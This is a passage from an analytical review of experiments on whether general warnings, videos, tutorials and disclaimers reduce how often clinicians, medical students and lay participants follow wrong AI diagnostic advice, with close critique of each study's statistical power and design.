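This suggests that much of the deference has nothing to do with AI, so a warning about AI would address only part of the cause. The experiment is less informative about clinicians who know that the source can err, because the instructions described both the AI and the radiologist as performing on par with experts in the field. It also had no group without advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement with it as a correct answer, whatever the physician proposed instead, so true accuracy in those cases may have been lower than they reported.

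Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, had 50 general practitioners (GPs) diagnose ten skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI tool. The tool was right about eight lesions but called one cancer benign and one benign lesion malignant. On these two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% after the GPs saw the tool's answer, and correct management plans fell from 54% to 25%. On five everyday lesions that the tool got right, correct diagnoses rose from 74% to 87%.

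The GPs started with moderate trust in this kind of AI support, averaging 61 out of 100, and their predisposition to trust was at most weakly related to how well they resisted the wrong answers. But they learned only after the study that the tool's diagnoses had not always been accurate.

Of these experiments, the trial in Pakistan offers the best evidence that clinicians had learned about AI's mistakes beforehand. Its physicians still seem to have lost about as much to wrong advice as the GPs did, perhaps 29 points on the altered cases against 24 for the GPs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and comparison groups differ, but it gives no sign that knowing about AI's mistakes strongly protected the physicians.

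### Why some clinicians hold steady

Wrong AI advice does not always mislead clinicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University in which primary care clinicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions with several forms of AI help. Lay people deferred to the AI, and wrong output hurt their performance more than right output helped it. The clinicians maintained their performance when the AI was wrong. Micocci's GPs also judged skin lesions, but they gave up half of their correct diagnoses.

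Xu's explanation is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. The study partly supports this, since people who saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis deferred more. But it can't be the full explanation, because Micocci's GPs and the dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's and still abandoned many correct ones. Among Pesapane's radiologists, the order made almost no difference.

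The difference in tasks may explain more of the contrast. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, so accepting wrong advice made their answer wrong. Clinicians gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, and a wrong suggestion can join such a list without displacing the right one. The Madrid consultations are consistent with this, since AI assistance clearly improved the doctors' lists of three diagnoses but had an inconclusive effect on their first choice. However, wrong suggestions still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they also received credit for their lists.

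Skill at the task matters too. In the study that Zewe describes, the people who performed worst without AI deferred to it most. In the experiment by Micocci and colleagues, the few GPs who resisted the wrong answers reported using a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, more regularly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists when the suggested category was wrong, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice.

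Dratsch's most experienced group was still wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong, and experience did not prevent errors among the Nottingham readers either. This may be because expertise helps a reader see why a visible suggestion is wrong, but not when the software has left a cancer unmarked and the reader moves on. Working conditions may also matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, reports that reliance on AI increased under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce it.

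Finally, some wrong advice is more convincing than other wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician saw no support in the citations, the physician gave up a right answer in only 2 of 25 decisions. When at least one citation seemed supportive, physicians did so in 15 of 23. The apparent support may not have caused all of the switching, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians who already leaned towards an answer may have read its citations more generously. But the gap is large enough that two studies of similar, equally vigilant clinicians could reach opposite results if one study's wrong answers looked better documented than the other's.

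A general warning doesn't change a clinician's skill or the quality of the evidence on the screen, but it might encourage clinicians to act on doubts they already have. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong, and the GPs in Micocci's study did not become significantly more confident after reading the tool's wrong answers. Acting on such doubts would help clinicians tell wrong advice from right, even though the warning contains nothing about the case.

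In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy as much as it did for radiologists who believed a human had written it. The first group already had the skepticism that a warning is meant to create, which gives some reason to doubt that general warnings stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice.

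## Randomised tests of warnings with medical students and radiologists

Three experiments come closest to testing whether a general warning changes how medical students or clinicians use AI advice. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice with or without ChatGPT's standard warning. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, showed some radiologists a video about the limitations of medical AI before they read mammograms. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, used one of two tutorials to teach radiologists about the abilities and pitfalls of a lung-scan tool. All three teams reported no significant effect on participants' decisions.

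The experiments tested different things, though. Only the mammogram experiment both included a group that received no caution and used advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Study | Participants and cases | What the researchers varied | Group with no caution? | Clearly wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 students, 3 vignettes each | Warning line shown or not | Yes | No |
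| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, study 2 | Part of a sample of 92 radiologists, 15 mammograms each | Negative, positive, mixed or no video | Yes | Yes, 8 of 30 suggestions |
| Ewals and colleagues | 20 radiologists, 7 CT scans each | Tutorial with or without questions | No | Some false nodules |

### What a null result can rule out

A null result is one that is not statistically significant, meaning that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large effect. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A null result is evidence that a warning does nothing useful only if every effect in that range is too small to matter.

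In consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran in Madrid, showing doctors a wrong suggestion did not significantly raise the odds that their diagnosis matched it, but the data were also compatible with a fivefold increase in those odds.

Whether a small effect justifies a warning depends on how much money and effort the warning takes. A line of text takes almost none to display, so a hospital would probably want one that reduced the number of wrong suggestions clinicians adopted from 15 to 12, provided that they still used the right ones.

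It also helps to know how large an effect would have to be for a study to have a good chance of finding it. By convention a good chance is 80%, which at the usual 5% significance level requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so

smallest reliably detectable effect ≈ 1.4 × half the width of the interval

If a study's confidence interval runs 10 percentage points either side of its estimate, the researchers would miss a true 10-point effect about half the time. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 14 points.

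### ChatGPT's warning and 186 medical students

In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, fourth-year medical students read a vignette that fitted two diagnoses and chose one. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to see this feedback either alone or with ChatGPT's standard two-sentence warning displayed prominently.

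Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the warning made no difference, was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59 (p = 0.84). Because students could only keep or change their diagnosis, these percentages are also the weight of advice in each group.

The interval is wide enough to be consistent with a warning that halves switching or one that doubles it. Starting from a switching rate of 15.3%, the lower end, an odds ratio of 0.46, corresponds to a rate of about 8%, and the upper end, 2.59, to about 32%. The formula above, applied to the logarithm of the odds ratio, shows that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the warning cut switching to about 5%. These conversions are approximate because the odds ratio comes from a model that compares odds for an individual student, not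 for a whole group.

The trial is evidence against the warning nearly eliminating switching, but it can't exclude a modest effect, such as the 5-point gap that Bailey and colleagues found between neutral and unflattering descriptions of an advisor. A 5-point drop here would cut the number of first diagnoses that students gave up by about a third.

The estimate is imprecise even though 186 students made three decisions each. If all 558 decisions had been independent, the interval for the odds ratio would have been a little over half as wide on the logarithmic scale. The extra width suggests that some students switched repeatedly and others never did, so a student's second and third decisions added little information. If the warning really has no effect, researchers would need about 540 students to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop, assuming each student's decisions were independent,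 or about 1,600 if each student either always or never switched.

Kıyak and colleagues explain the null result by a credibility threshold. Drawing on the judge-advisor model, they propose that students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that their use of its advice was close to its minimum, so further cautions had limited effect.

The explanation is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The researchers infer low credibility from the low rate of switching. They judge that rate low by comparing it with the 0.30 average from numerical estimates, which is a poor benchmark for a choice between two diagnoses.

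The ambiguity of the cases may also help explain the low rate. After weighing the evidence and preferring one diagnosis, a student read an argument for the other, based on the same case. She had a good reason to switch only if she thought ChatGPT's judgement was better than hers. A student who thought ChatGPT was as good as she was could reasonably keep her diagnosis, giving the same answer as a student who thought it was worthless, although a warning might affect the two differently.

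The published interval is consistent with the warning having cut the rate from 15% to 8%, so 15% isn't clearly the minimum. Some students may switch answers whatever the advisor's reputation, because an argument reminds them of something they overlooked, but the trial can't show how many.

A more direct test would attribute the same arguments, on the same vignettes, to a respected senior physician. If students still switched only 15% of the time, the attribution to ChatGPT would explain little of the low rate. If they switched much more often, and a caution reduced switching for the physician but not for ChatGPT, that would support the credibility explanation. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives some reason to expect the first result, since physicians' accuracy did not differ significantly according to whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a radiologist.

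Familiarity with the warning could also explain the result, even without a floor effect. Students who used ChatGPT had probably seen its warning many times, so those who weren't shown it in the trial could still remember it.

Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who saw no warning (p = 0.059). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0 to 18 percentage points. If the difference is real, it suggests that students had not stopped noticing the warning and that it made them think more about why they disagreed, even though they disagreed no more often. But students who write down their reasons have not necessarily looked anything up, and many who saw no warning also wrote down theirs.

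Neither diagnosis in the trial was wrong, so it couldn't show whether students went on making avoidable mistakes, although the paper's title says that ChatGPT's warnings "fail". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the trial more accurately than that title does. In a table of earlier research, it classes the trial as a test of a "general warning" and lists the outcome as "diagnostic advice-taking behavior".

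Students can also learn little by checking ambiguous cases. A student could find a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose by looking it up, but if two diagnoses fit equally well, she may follow the instruction to "check important info" and still be unable to choose between them. A warning that worked by prompting people to check would therefore have looked ineffective in this trial.

The researchers also had ChatGPT disagree with the student every time. In practice, a chatbot often agrees with a clinician's first idea, and this may make her more likely to be persuaded when it disagrees. Students who saw only disagreement may have started to discount ChatGPT's advice, which would reduce the effect a warning could have.

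### Videos shown to radiologists before they read mammograms

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues studied practising radiologists and planted wrong suggestions. In study 2, they randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group watched a video on the "pitfalls and limitations of AI tools for making medical diagnosis", another watched one on the tools' effectiveness and potential, a third watched one covering both sides, and a control group watched none. In the videos, authorities in medical AI and imaging informatics presented facts about AI in medicine.

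The negative video was a general warning because it did not identify which suggestions would be wrong. It was longer than ChatGPT's one-sentence warning and featured speakers, and radiologists saw it only once, before the first case. It was probably a stronger message than a single sentence, but radiologists could forget it by the tenth mammogram.

The radiologists then read 15 mammograms in a fixed order and scored each breast on BI-RADS, a standard five-point scale that runs from normal to a strong suspicion of cancer. They could click a button to see an AI suggestion for each breast. The researchers had invented the suggestions but told participants that a real AI would support them. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, half of them too high and half too low. Six were off by one point and two by two points. Radiologists in all four groups could also open a heatmap, which coloured the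 areas that had supposedly influenced the AI, and a chart of case characteristics.

The paper's totals of 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions cover both of its studies. Study 1 had three further groups, which saw different amounts of explanation and no video. The number of radiologists in study 2 is not in the main text. If the researchers split the 92 evenly across the seven groups, each group had about 13 radiologists, and study 2 had about 53, who made about 1,580 decisions.

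The main text reports only that diagnosis errors in study 2 did not differ significantly between the four groups, without giving error rates for each group, an effect size or an interval. In the two studies combined, radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

This null result rules out very little. With thirteen radiologists each judging eight wrong suggestions, a group would make about 105 decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the negative video would have had to raise accuracy on wrong suggestions from 28% to about 46% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the control group. The increase probably had to be even larger, because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be alike. A warning that helped radiologists resist an extra one in ten wrong suggestions would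 be valuable, but a study of this size would usually fail to detect that effect.

The way the researchers measured error may have made an effect still harder to see. They reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 points for radiologists with more and less experience of AI tools. Since 36% of all decisions were wrong by at least a point, the averages can be that close to zero only if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. The errors in the wrong suggestions also cancelled out, so a radiologist who copied all 30 suggestions would have had an average error of exactly zero, the same as one who scored every breast correctly. If the researchers also compared the video groups on this average, they could have found no difference between a group that followed every wrong suggestion and a group that rejected them all.

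Even a count of all errors could miss a drop in mistakes on the 8 wrong AI suggestions if participants made new mistakes on the 22 right ones. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven numbers of right and wrong suggestions limited how well they could analyse the two separately within each group.

A video that simply made radiologists disagree with the AI more often would probably have added errors, unless the new disagreements were much better chosen than the existing ones. In the pooled data, when radiologists departed from an AI suggestion, their own score was wrong 70% of the time. Overall, the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the radiologists.

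In the descriptive results, time per mammogram did not differ significantly between groups, so there is no sign that the negative video made radiologists look longer. The video also does not seem to have discouraged them from consulting the AI. The group that watched it seems to have accounted for only 6% of the correct decisions made without opening the AI's suggestion, compared with about 14% if the seven groups had contributed equally. The group that saw both sides accounted for 25%. With perhaps 13 radiologists in each group, one or two people with unusual habits could produce differences like these.

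Some radiologists saw a correct suggestion and gave a lower score anyway. Radiologists who had not watched the positive video made 96% of these decisions, but they made up six of the seven groups, so about 86% would be expected by chance. The difference weakly suggests that a favourable message reduces underreliance. It does not show that a cautionary message increases it.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general message about AI had a weak influence on the radiologists compared with the specific images, heatmaps and suggestions in front of them. That fits the argument that giving the same warning about every suggestion gives people no reason to reject one rather than another.

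The result also bears on the credibility explanation that Kıyak and colleagues proposed for their students. The radiologists opened the AI's suggestions in 84% of the tasks and usually gave a wrong score when the suggestion was wrong, so a cautionary video had plenty of room to reduce their errors. And 71% of them had no experience with AI or older computer-aided detection tools, so many probably learned something from the video that regular users would already know. If low credibility were the main reason that cautions fail, an effect should have been easier to find among these radiologists than among the students. But study 2 was not large enough to find one, which weakens the comparison.

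The setting adds uncertainty. Participants worked online on their own screens, whenever and wherever they chose. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they might have relied on the AI more than breast specialists would. The AI's suggestion was also wrong for one breast in more than half of the mammograms, so even the control group may have learned from the cases to distrust it.

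### Two tutorials for a lung-scan tool

Ewals and colleagues gave radiologists more detailed teaching than either of the other teams did. They recruited 16 radiologists, a nuclear radiologist and three trainees from seven Dutch hospitals. The AI tool marked lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and estimated whether each was malignant.

Both tutorials introduced the tool's abilities and common pitfalls step by step, using three example scans that included obvious cancers, harmless features the tool had wrongly marked, and nodules it had missed. Half of the radiologists received this information passively in an "informative" tutorial. The other half received a "reflective" tutorial, which also asked them four questions about what the tool could and couldn't do and gave feedback on their answers.

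Every radiologist in this study learned that the tool marks harmless features and misses real nodules. The study compared a warning alone with a warning plus a quiz, so it is useful evidence about ways of teaching a tool's limits, but it can't show whether teaching them changes decisions.

After the tutorial, each radiologist assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's output. The AI output led to these changes:

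| Assessment | Changed, of 140 | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 (19%) | 23 added nodules |
| Probability of cancer | 32 (23%) | 24 increased it |
| Follow-up advice | 12 (9%) | 8 recommended earlier follow-up |

The type of tutorial made no significant difference to any of them. Ewals and colleagues had predicted that radiologists given the reflective tutorial would use the AI's recommendations more often, because they would better understand when to follow them. So even a significant result in the predicted direction would not have shown that the tutorial made radiologists more cautious.

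The researchers had planned the study to detect a large difference, with radiologists in one group changing 30% of their assessments and those in the other changing 10%. They calculated that this required 124 assessments, provided that assessments by the same radiologist were not much more alike than assessments by different ones. For the probability of cancer, that condition seems not to have held, since differences between individual radiologists accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether they made a change. With seven scans each, that inflates the variance of a comparison between groups by roughly

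1 + (7 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.2

so the 140 assessments carried about as much information as 64 independent ones. The chance of detecting the planned 20-point difference would then be only a little over half. Ewals and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study and say that finding smaller effects would require more radiologists and more scans.

With the same adjustment, an interval for the difference between tutorials would extend about 20 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Radiologists changed 23% of assessments overall, so an interval that wide includes nearly every difference a hospital might care about.

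A better tutorial could also have prevented little harm. Radiologists gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 assessments on their own and in 100 with AI. They changed seven recommendations from wrong to right and only one from right to wrong. A tutorial that eliminated overreliance on follow-up advice would have prevented one wrong decision in 140.

The low number partly reflects the choice of scans. All seven came from patients with cancer, and the tool mostly made radiologists more concerned, which was usually right. In healthy patients, the same added concern could have led to unnecessary scans or biopsies. The tool had marked at least one false nodule in four of the seven scans, but the researchers did not analyse how radiologists responded to the false ones. That analysis would have been a much better test of whether teaching about pitfalls prevents errors.

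The tool also showed all radiologists the chance that each "malignant" classification was correct, which was only 38% even at its highest level of confidence. Anyone who understood that figure already had a stronger warning about the nodule than a general tutorial could give. According to the researchers, however, radiologists found the figures difficult to interpret.

The clearest result was that radiologists knew more about the tool after the tutorial. Their average score on 11 questions about its abilities and limits rose from 5.7 to 8.6, and did not change significantly after they had read the seven scans with the tool. Their ratings of trust in the tool did not change significantly after the tutorial.

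The study compared trust over time without randomising the radiologists, and stable trust may have been appropriate. A radiologist who learns that a tool misses some nodules and correctly finds others may have no reason to trust it less overall. But the study does show that a warning has two separate things to achieve, because clinicians can understand and remember what a tool gets wrong without becoming more sceptical of it. It is unclear from the study whether the radiologists used their new knowledge when they judged individual nodules.

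Trust ratings did fall among radiologists who saw an explanation for each classification, listing features such as the nodule's size and outline. Some noticed that the tool gave different predictions for nodules with similar features. But neither the type of output nor the type of tutorial significantly affected how often radiologists changed their assessments. With 20 participants, the study may have missed an effect.

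### Newer experiments with practising clinicians

As of early October 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned practising clinicians to see the same AI output with or without a fixed caution, then counted how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions. The closest is the 2023 mammogram experiment, which used a video instead of a fixed caution.

Research on how clinicians use AI has mostly examined factors other than general warnings. Jackson and colleagues reviewed studies published up to May 2025 with at least 30 participants, and found that the commonly studied factors were clinicians' expertise, explanations of the AI's output, whether the advice was correct, and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI. The review includes one study in which educational interventions had no effect on trust in AI, and another in which clinicians trusted a system more after seeing its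 performance figures. Honest information about an AI system may therefore increase clinicians' reliance on it if the system performs better than they had assumed.

Recent experiments with clinicians have varied the advice rather than the warning, as in the trial of AI-trained physicians that NEJM Clinician summarised. The October 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, in which most participants were nurses, compared correct and incorrect recommendations. Participants reported less trust in the incorrect ones on average but still accepted half of them. The pilot can't show whether a general warning would have led them to act on their lower trust.

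The same paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists did not rely much on AI advice, and relied more on correct than incorrect advice. A warning would have less overreliance to prevent among those dermatologists than among the nurses, so the same warning could have different effects in the two groups.

Physicians can also find it hard to learn from direct evidence that an AI system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI system classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all the patients were equally sensitive. Practising physicians treated a series of these patients and saw outcomes from which they could have discovered that the classification was false, but they struggled to do so. A general warning contains much less information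 than those outcomes, but it could encourage physicians to pay attention to them. Repeating the experiment with a randomised warning at the start would test whether it does.

Researchers have tested disclaimers on medical advice more directly with the public. For example, *But it sounded confident* tested how accuracy, tone and disclaimers affect people's medical decisions. The registered trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences involves physicians, but it does not test a general warning on its own.

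## Experiments with the public in medical settings

The strongest evidence that a general warning can work comes from a study of people with no medical training, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In three experiments, participants classified pictures of tissue samples for a fictitious disease, with help from a simulated AI system that kept making the same mistake. In the second experiment, a one-sentence warning reduced by about 40% how often participants copied that mistake. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice.

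### An AI system with one blind spot

Participants imagined that they were clinicians looking for a fictitious syndrome in pictures of dark and light cells. The more common colour in each picture determined the diagnosis. Some participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others learned the reverse. Everyone first practised on 12 pictures and had to classify at least five of the last six correctly. Those who failed could repeat the practice once, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed again, so everyone in the final results could do the task without help.

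They then classified 60 samples with the AI. A label above each picture read "positive" or "negative", and it was wrong for 10 of the 60. In Experiments 2 and 3, those ten were always the samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. The first ten labels participants saw were all correct. Finally, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI. Five were of the type the AI had mislabelled, so the researchers could test whether people would repeat its mistake on their own.

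Before starting, participants in both AI groups of Experiments 2 and 3 read that AI recommendations "can help to reduce human error". The warned group also read that AI systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". This warning is general because it doesn't identify which samples the AI misreads. It appeared once, on its own screen, unlike the line under a chatbot's answer.

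The unwarned group read only the praise, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a caution to an endorsement. Some of that effect may have come from cancelling the endorsement. A caution might have a smaller effect in a product without such an endorsement.

### A warning that worked, then mostly did not

The table gives the share of errors on the samples that the AI always misclassified. A false positive is a healthy sample that the AI labeled diseased, and a false negative is a diseased sample that it labeled healthy.

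| Group | AI on | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, false positives, warning | 15% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, false positives, no warning | 35% | 31% |
| Experiment 2, false negatives, warning | 19% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, false negatives, no warning | 24% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning but no AI | 4% | 6% |

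Experiment 2 had 198 participants, and the warning had a significant effect across both phases (p = 0.005). It seems to have helped more against false positives than false negatives, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.11), so the figures for both error types combined are a better guide. With the AI on, warned participants made errors on about 17% of the affected samples, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 22 percentage points for the reduction.

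The warning also had almost no effect on how participants handled correct advice. On the 50 samples that the AI labelled correctly, their error rate was about 1.5% with the warning and 1.2% without it. The samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones allow a fairer comparison, because they were about as close to an even split as the ones the AI mislabelled. Both groups made errors on 6% of these. If the warning had only made participants less willing to accept advice, by enough to explain the fall from 30% to 17%, their error rate on these samples should have roughly doubled. It did not rise, so the warned participants were better at telling right advice from wrong.

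Experiment 3 was a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. It had 243 participants, including a new group that worked without AI throughout. This time, while the AI was on, the warned group made errors on 32% of the affected samples and the unwarned group on 35%. The interval around that 3-point reduction runs from about 9 points more errors with the warning to 15 points fewer.

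That range includes the 12-point reduction from Experiment 2, so the replication did not confirm the benefit or rule it out. A simple pooling of the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. A 9-point reduction would prevent a little over a quarter of the errors that unwarned participants made. The pooled estimate is probably better than either experiment's alone, but it depends heavily on Experiment 2. The researchers changed little between the experiments apart from adding messages about whether the AI was on or off, and there is no obvious reason why those would have weakened the warning.

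Even a quarter is small compared with the harm the AI caused. People working alone misclassified only 4% of these samples, so in Experiment 3 the AI raised warned participants' error rate eightfold.

### The claim of protection after the AI was switched off

Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning in Experiment 3 gave some protection against reproducing the AI's mistake. They base this on the final phase, when everyone worked without the AI. Unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than the group that had never had AI (24% against 6%, p = 0.001). Warned participants, at 15%, did not differ significantly from that group (p = 0.485).

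The reasoning is weak because it includes no comparison of the warned and unwarned participants. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other, which can happen even when two groups fall on either side of a significance threshold. At 15%, the warned group was 9 points above the people who worked without AI and 9 points below the unwarned group. The same data could support a claim that the warning left half of the damage in place.

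The p-value of 0.485 also makes the warned group look more like the control group than it was. It is corrected for many comparisons, apparently all 36 pairs among the nine combinations of three groups and three blocks of trials. Without the correction, the test statistic (t = 2.08) gives a p-value of about 0.04. The correction is a reasonable way to limit false positives, but it also makes real differences harder to detect, so a high corrected p-value is weak evidence that two groups are alike.

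Comparing warned and unwarned participants directly gives more support for the warning than this argument does. The gap between them was 9 points, with an approximate interval from 0 to 18, which is just short of significance even before any correction. The equivalent gap in Experiment 2 was about 14 points, and pooling the two gives about 12, with an interval from 5 to 18. This is fairly good evidence that warned participants made fewer of the AI's mistakes once they were working alone. There is weaker evidence that they resisted its advice while they could see it.

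The second effect matters more for a hospital, because clinicians who keep using a tool will mostly make decisions with its output on the screen. The lasting effect still matters for clinicians who train with AI and later work without it, or whose system goes down.

### Why the task suited a warning

Participants could check a label in a moment by looking at the picture on the screen, which nearly always showed enough to tell whether the label was wrong. If a general warning works by prompting people to check, these were close to the easiest conditions for it to work in. The result in Experiment 2 fits that explanation, because a second look would show participants which labels were right and which were wrong.

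In the final phase, participants also classified five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so looking again could not reveal a correct answer. In Experiment 2, warned participants chose the answer that matched the AI's earlier bias 59% of the time and unwarned participants 66%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.28). In Experiment 3, people who had worked with the AI leaned towards its bias more than people who had not. The warning had no clear effect on these ambiguous pictures, much as in the trial with medical students, where each vignette fitted two diagnoses.

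The AI was also much less accurate than the people using it. In Experiment 3, participants without AI misclassified about 3% of the first 60 samples, while the AI misclassified 17%. The unwarned group, which used the AI, misclassified about 6.5% of the same samples. They would have done better to ignore it, so extra wariness was unlikely to make their results worse. Vicente and Matute recognise that warnings can also create too much distrust, and cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

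It is less clear how the warning affected participants' thinking. In Experiment 2, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. In Experiment 3, the figures were 85% and 81%, and those who noticed errors in either group estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the actual rate. The two groups' trust in healthcare AI was also nearly identical, at 6.2 and 6.3 on a nine-point scale. Perhaps the warning failed in the replication because most people noticed the mistakes without it. But both groups still repeated many of the AI's mistakes, so noticing that it made errors was not enough to stop people from following them.

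Experiment 1 tested the effect of stating the AI's error rate, using 175 students and an AI that misread a different type of sample. Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the affected samples, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who read neither statement. Students who read neither statement estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its wrong advice more often than the others did.

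### Disclaimers beneath chatbot advice

Chatbot advice differs from a one-word label on a picture because it comes with reasons and often concerns the user's own symptoms. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Some replies were wrong, some sounded tentative and some carried a disclaimer. Participants rated how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that they would follow it and that they would seek a second opinion.

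The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% across the eight without one. These ranges overlap almost completely, but they are weak evidence of whether disclaimers work, because the researchers did not vary the disclaimer separately from the other features of the exchanges.

Five of the replies were wrong, and only one of those had a disclaimer. It told a user with recurring heartburn to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this did not replace a professional opinion. Of the participants, 89% would seek a second opinion on this reply. But 77% also judged the advice inaccurate, the highest share for any of the 15 replies, so they had good reason to be cautious even without the disclaimer. About as many people wanted a second opinion on a wrong reply about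 a rash, which had no disclaimer.

Every participant saw the same 15 exchanges in the same order, so the survey cannot separate the effect of a disclaimer from any suspicion that people carried over from earlier wrong answers. A proper test would have shown the same heartburn reply to some people with the disclaimer and to others without it.

The disclaimers, which an AI tool wrote along with the rest of the exchanges, also varied. They included a statement that the chatbot could not diagnose and a request to consult a healthcare provider. Neither is quite a warning that the system makes mistakes. In one exchange about chest pain, the chatbot told the user to call the emergency services and added that its advice did not replace medical care. Agreeing to seek a second opinion therefore meant following the chatbot's advice in that exchange, but rejecting it in the heartburn exchange.

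The measurements also have problems. Participants reported what they would do about an imaginary symptom, which takes less effort than making an appointment. The researchers labelled the replies accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's check. Some of the published percentages are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 41% of participants agreed with seeking a second opinion after a wrong reply about a feverish child, but that no more than 16% disagreed and no more than 21% were neutral in any exchange without a disclaimer. These add up to at most 78%, rather than 100%. The 41% figure is the low end of the range of agreement for exchanges without a disclaimer, so that range is doubtful.

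The survey is more informative about which mistakes people miss. Only 11% thought the dismissive heartburn advice was accurate, but 36% accepted a reply that attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration. The headache mistake was more plausible, and that reply had no disclaimer. The survey did not test whether a disclaimer would have helped there, which is the important question.

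Denecke and Gabarron call the study exploratory and acknowledge most of these limits. They may well be right that simple disclaimers are not a dependable safeguard, but the survey would have been nearly as inconclusive even if disclaimers worked well.

### Whether a disclaimer raises trust

Todkar makes the stronger claim, in the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap*, that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". That would fit the idea that people see a warning as a sign of candour, but the survey data do not test it.

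Todkar collected 99 trust ratings for paragraphs without a disclaimer and 279 for paragraphs with one, but the paper does not compare the two sets. It reports trust by subject and by the presence of persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". The only result it gives by disclaimer is how much participants felt the disclaimer had influenced them.

Todkar treats the high overall trust rating, an average of 3.9 out of 5, as evidence that disclaimers fail. But the paragraphs contained general, neutral information, and he did not plant errors in them, so readers who trusted them were not being overconfident. A reader who considered the disclaimer and judged the paragraph sound would have given the same high rating as one who ignored it.

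We can learn even less about warnings of error from the medical items, because their disclaimer described the text as general information and "not medical advice" without mentioning mistakes. Only the items on AI warned that the information might be inaccurate. Participants trusted the medical paragraphs most, at 4.15, compared with 3.84 for the AI ones. Each subject had its own disclaimer, so that gap could come from the subject, the wording of the disclaimer or both.

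Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages at the top of a page. For the AI items, participants rated the influence of a top banner at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. That difference is too small to be evidence of banner blindness, and the 3.12 appears to be the average for all three subject areas, not for the AI items alone.

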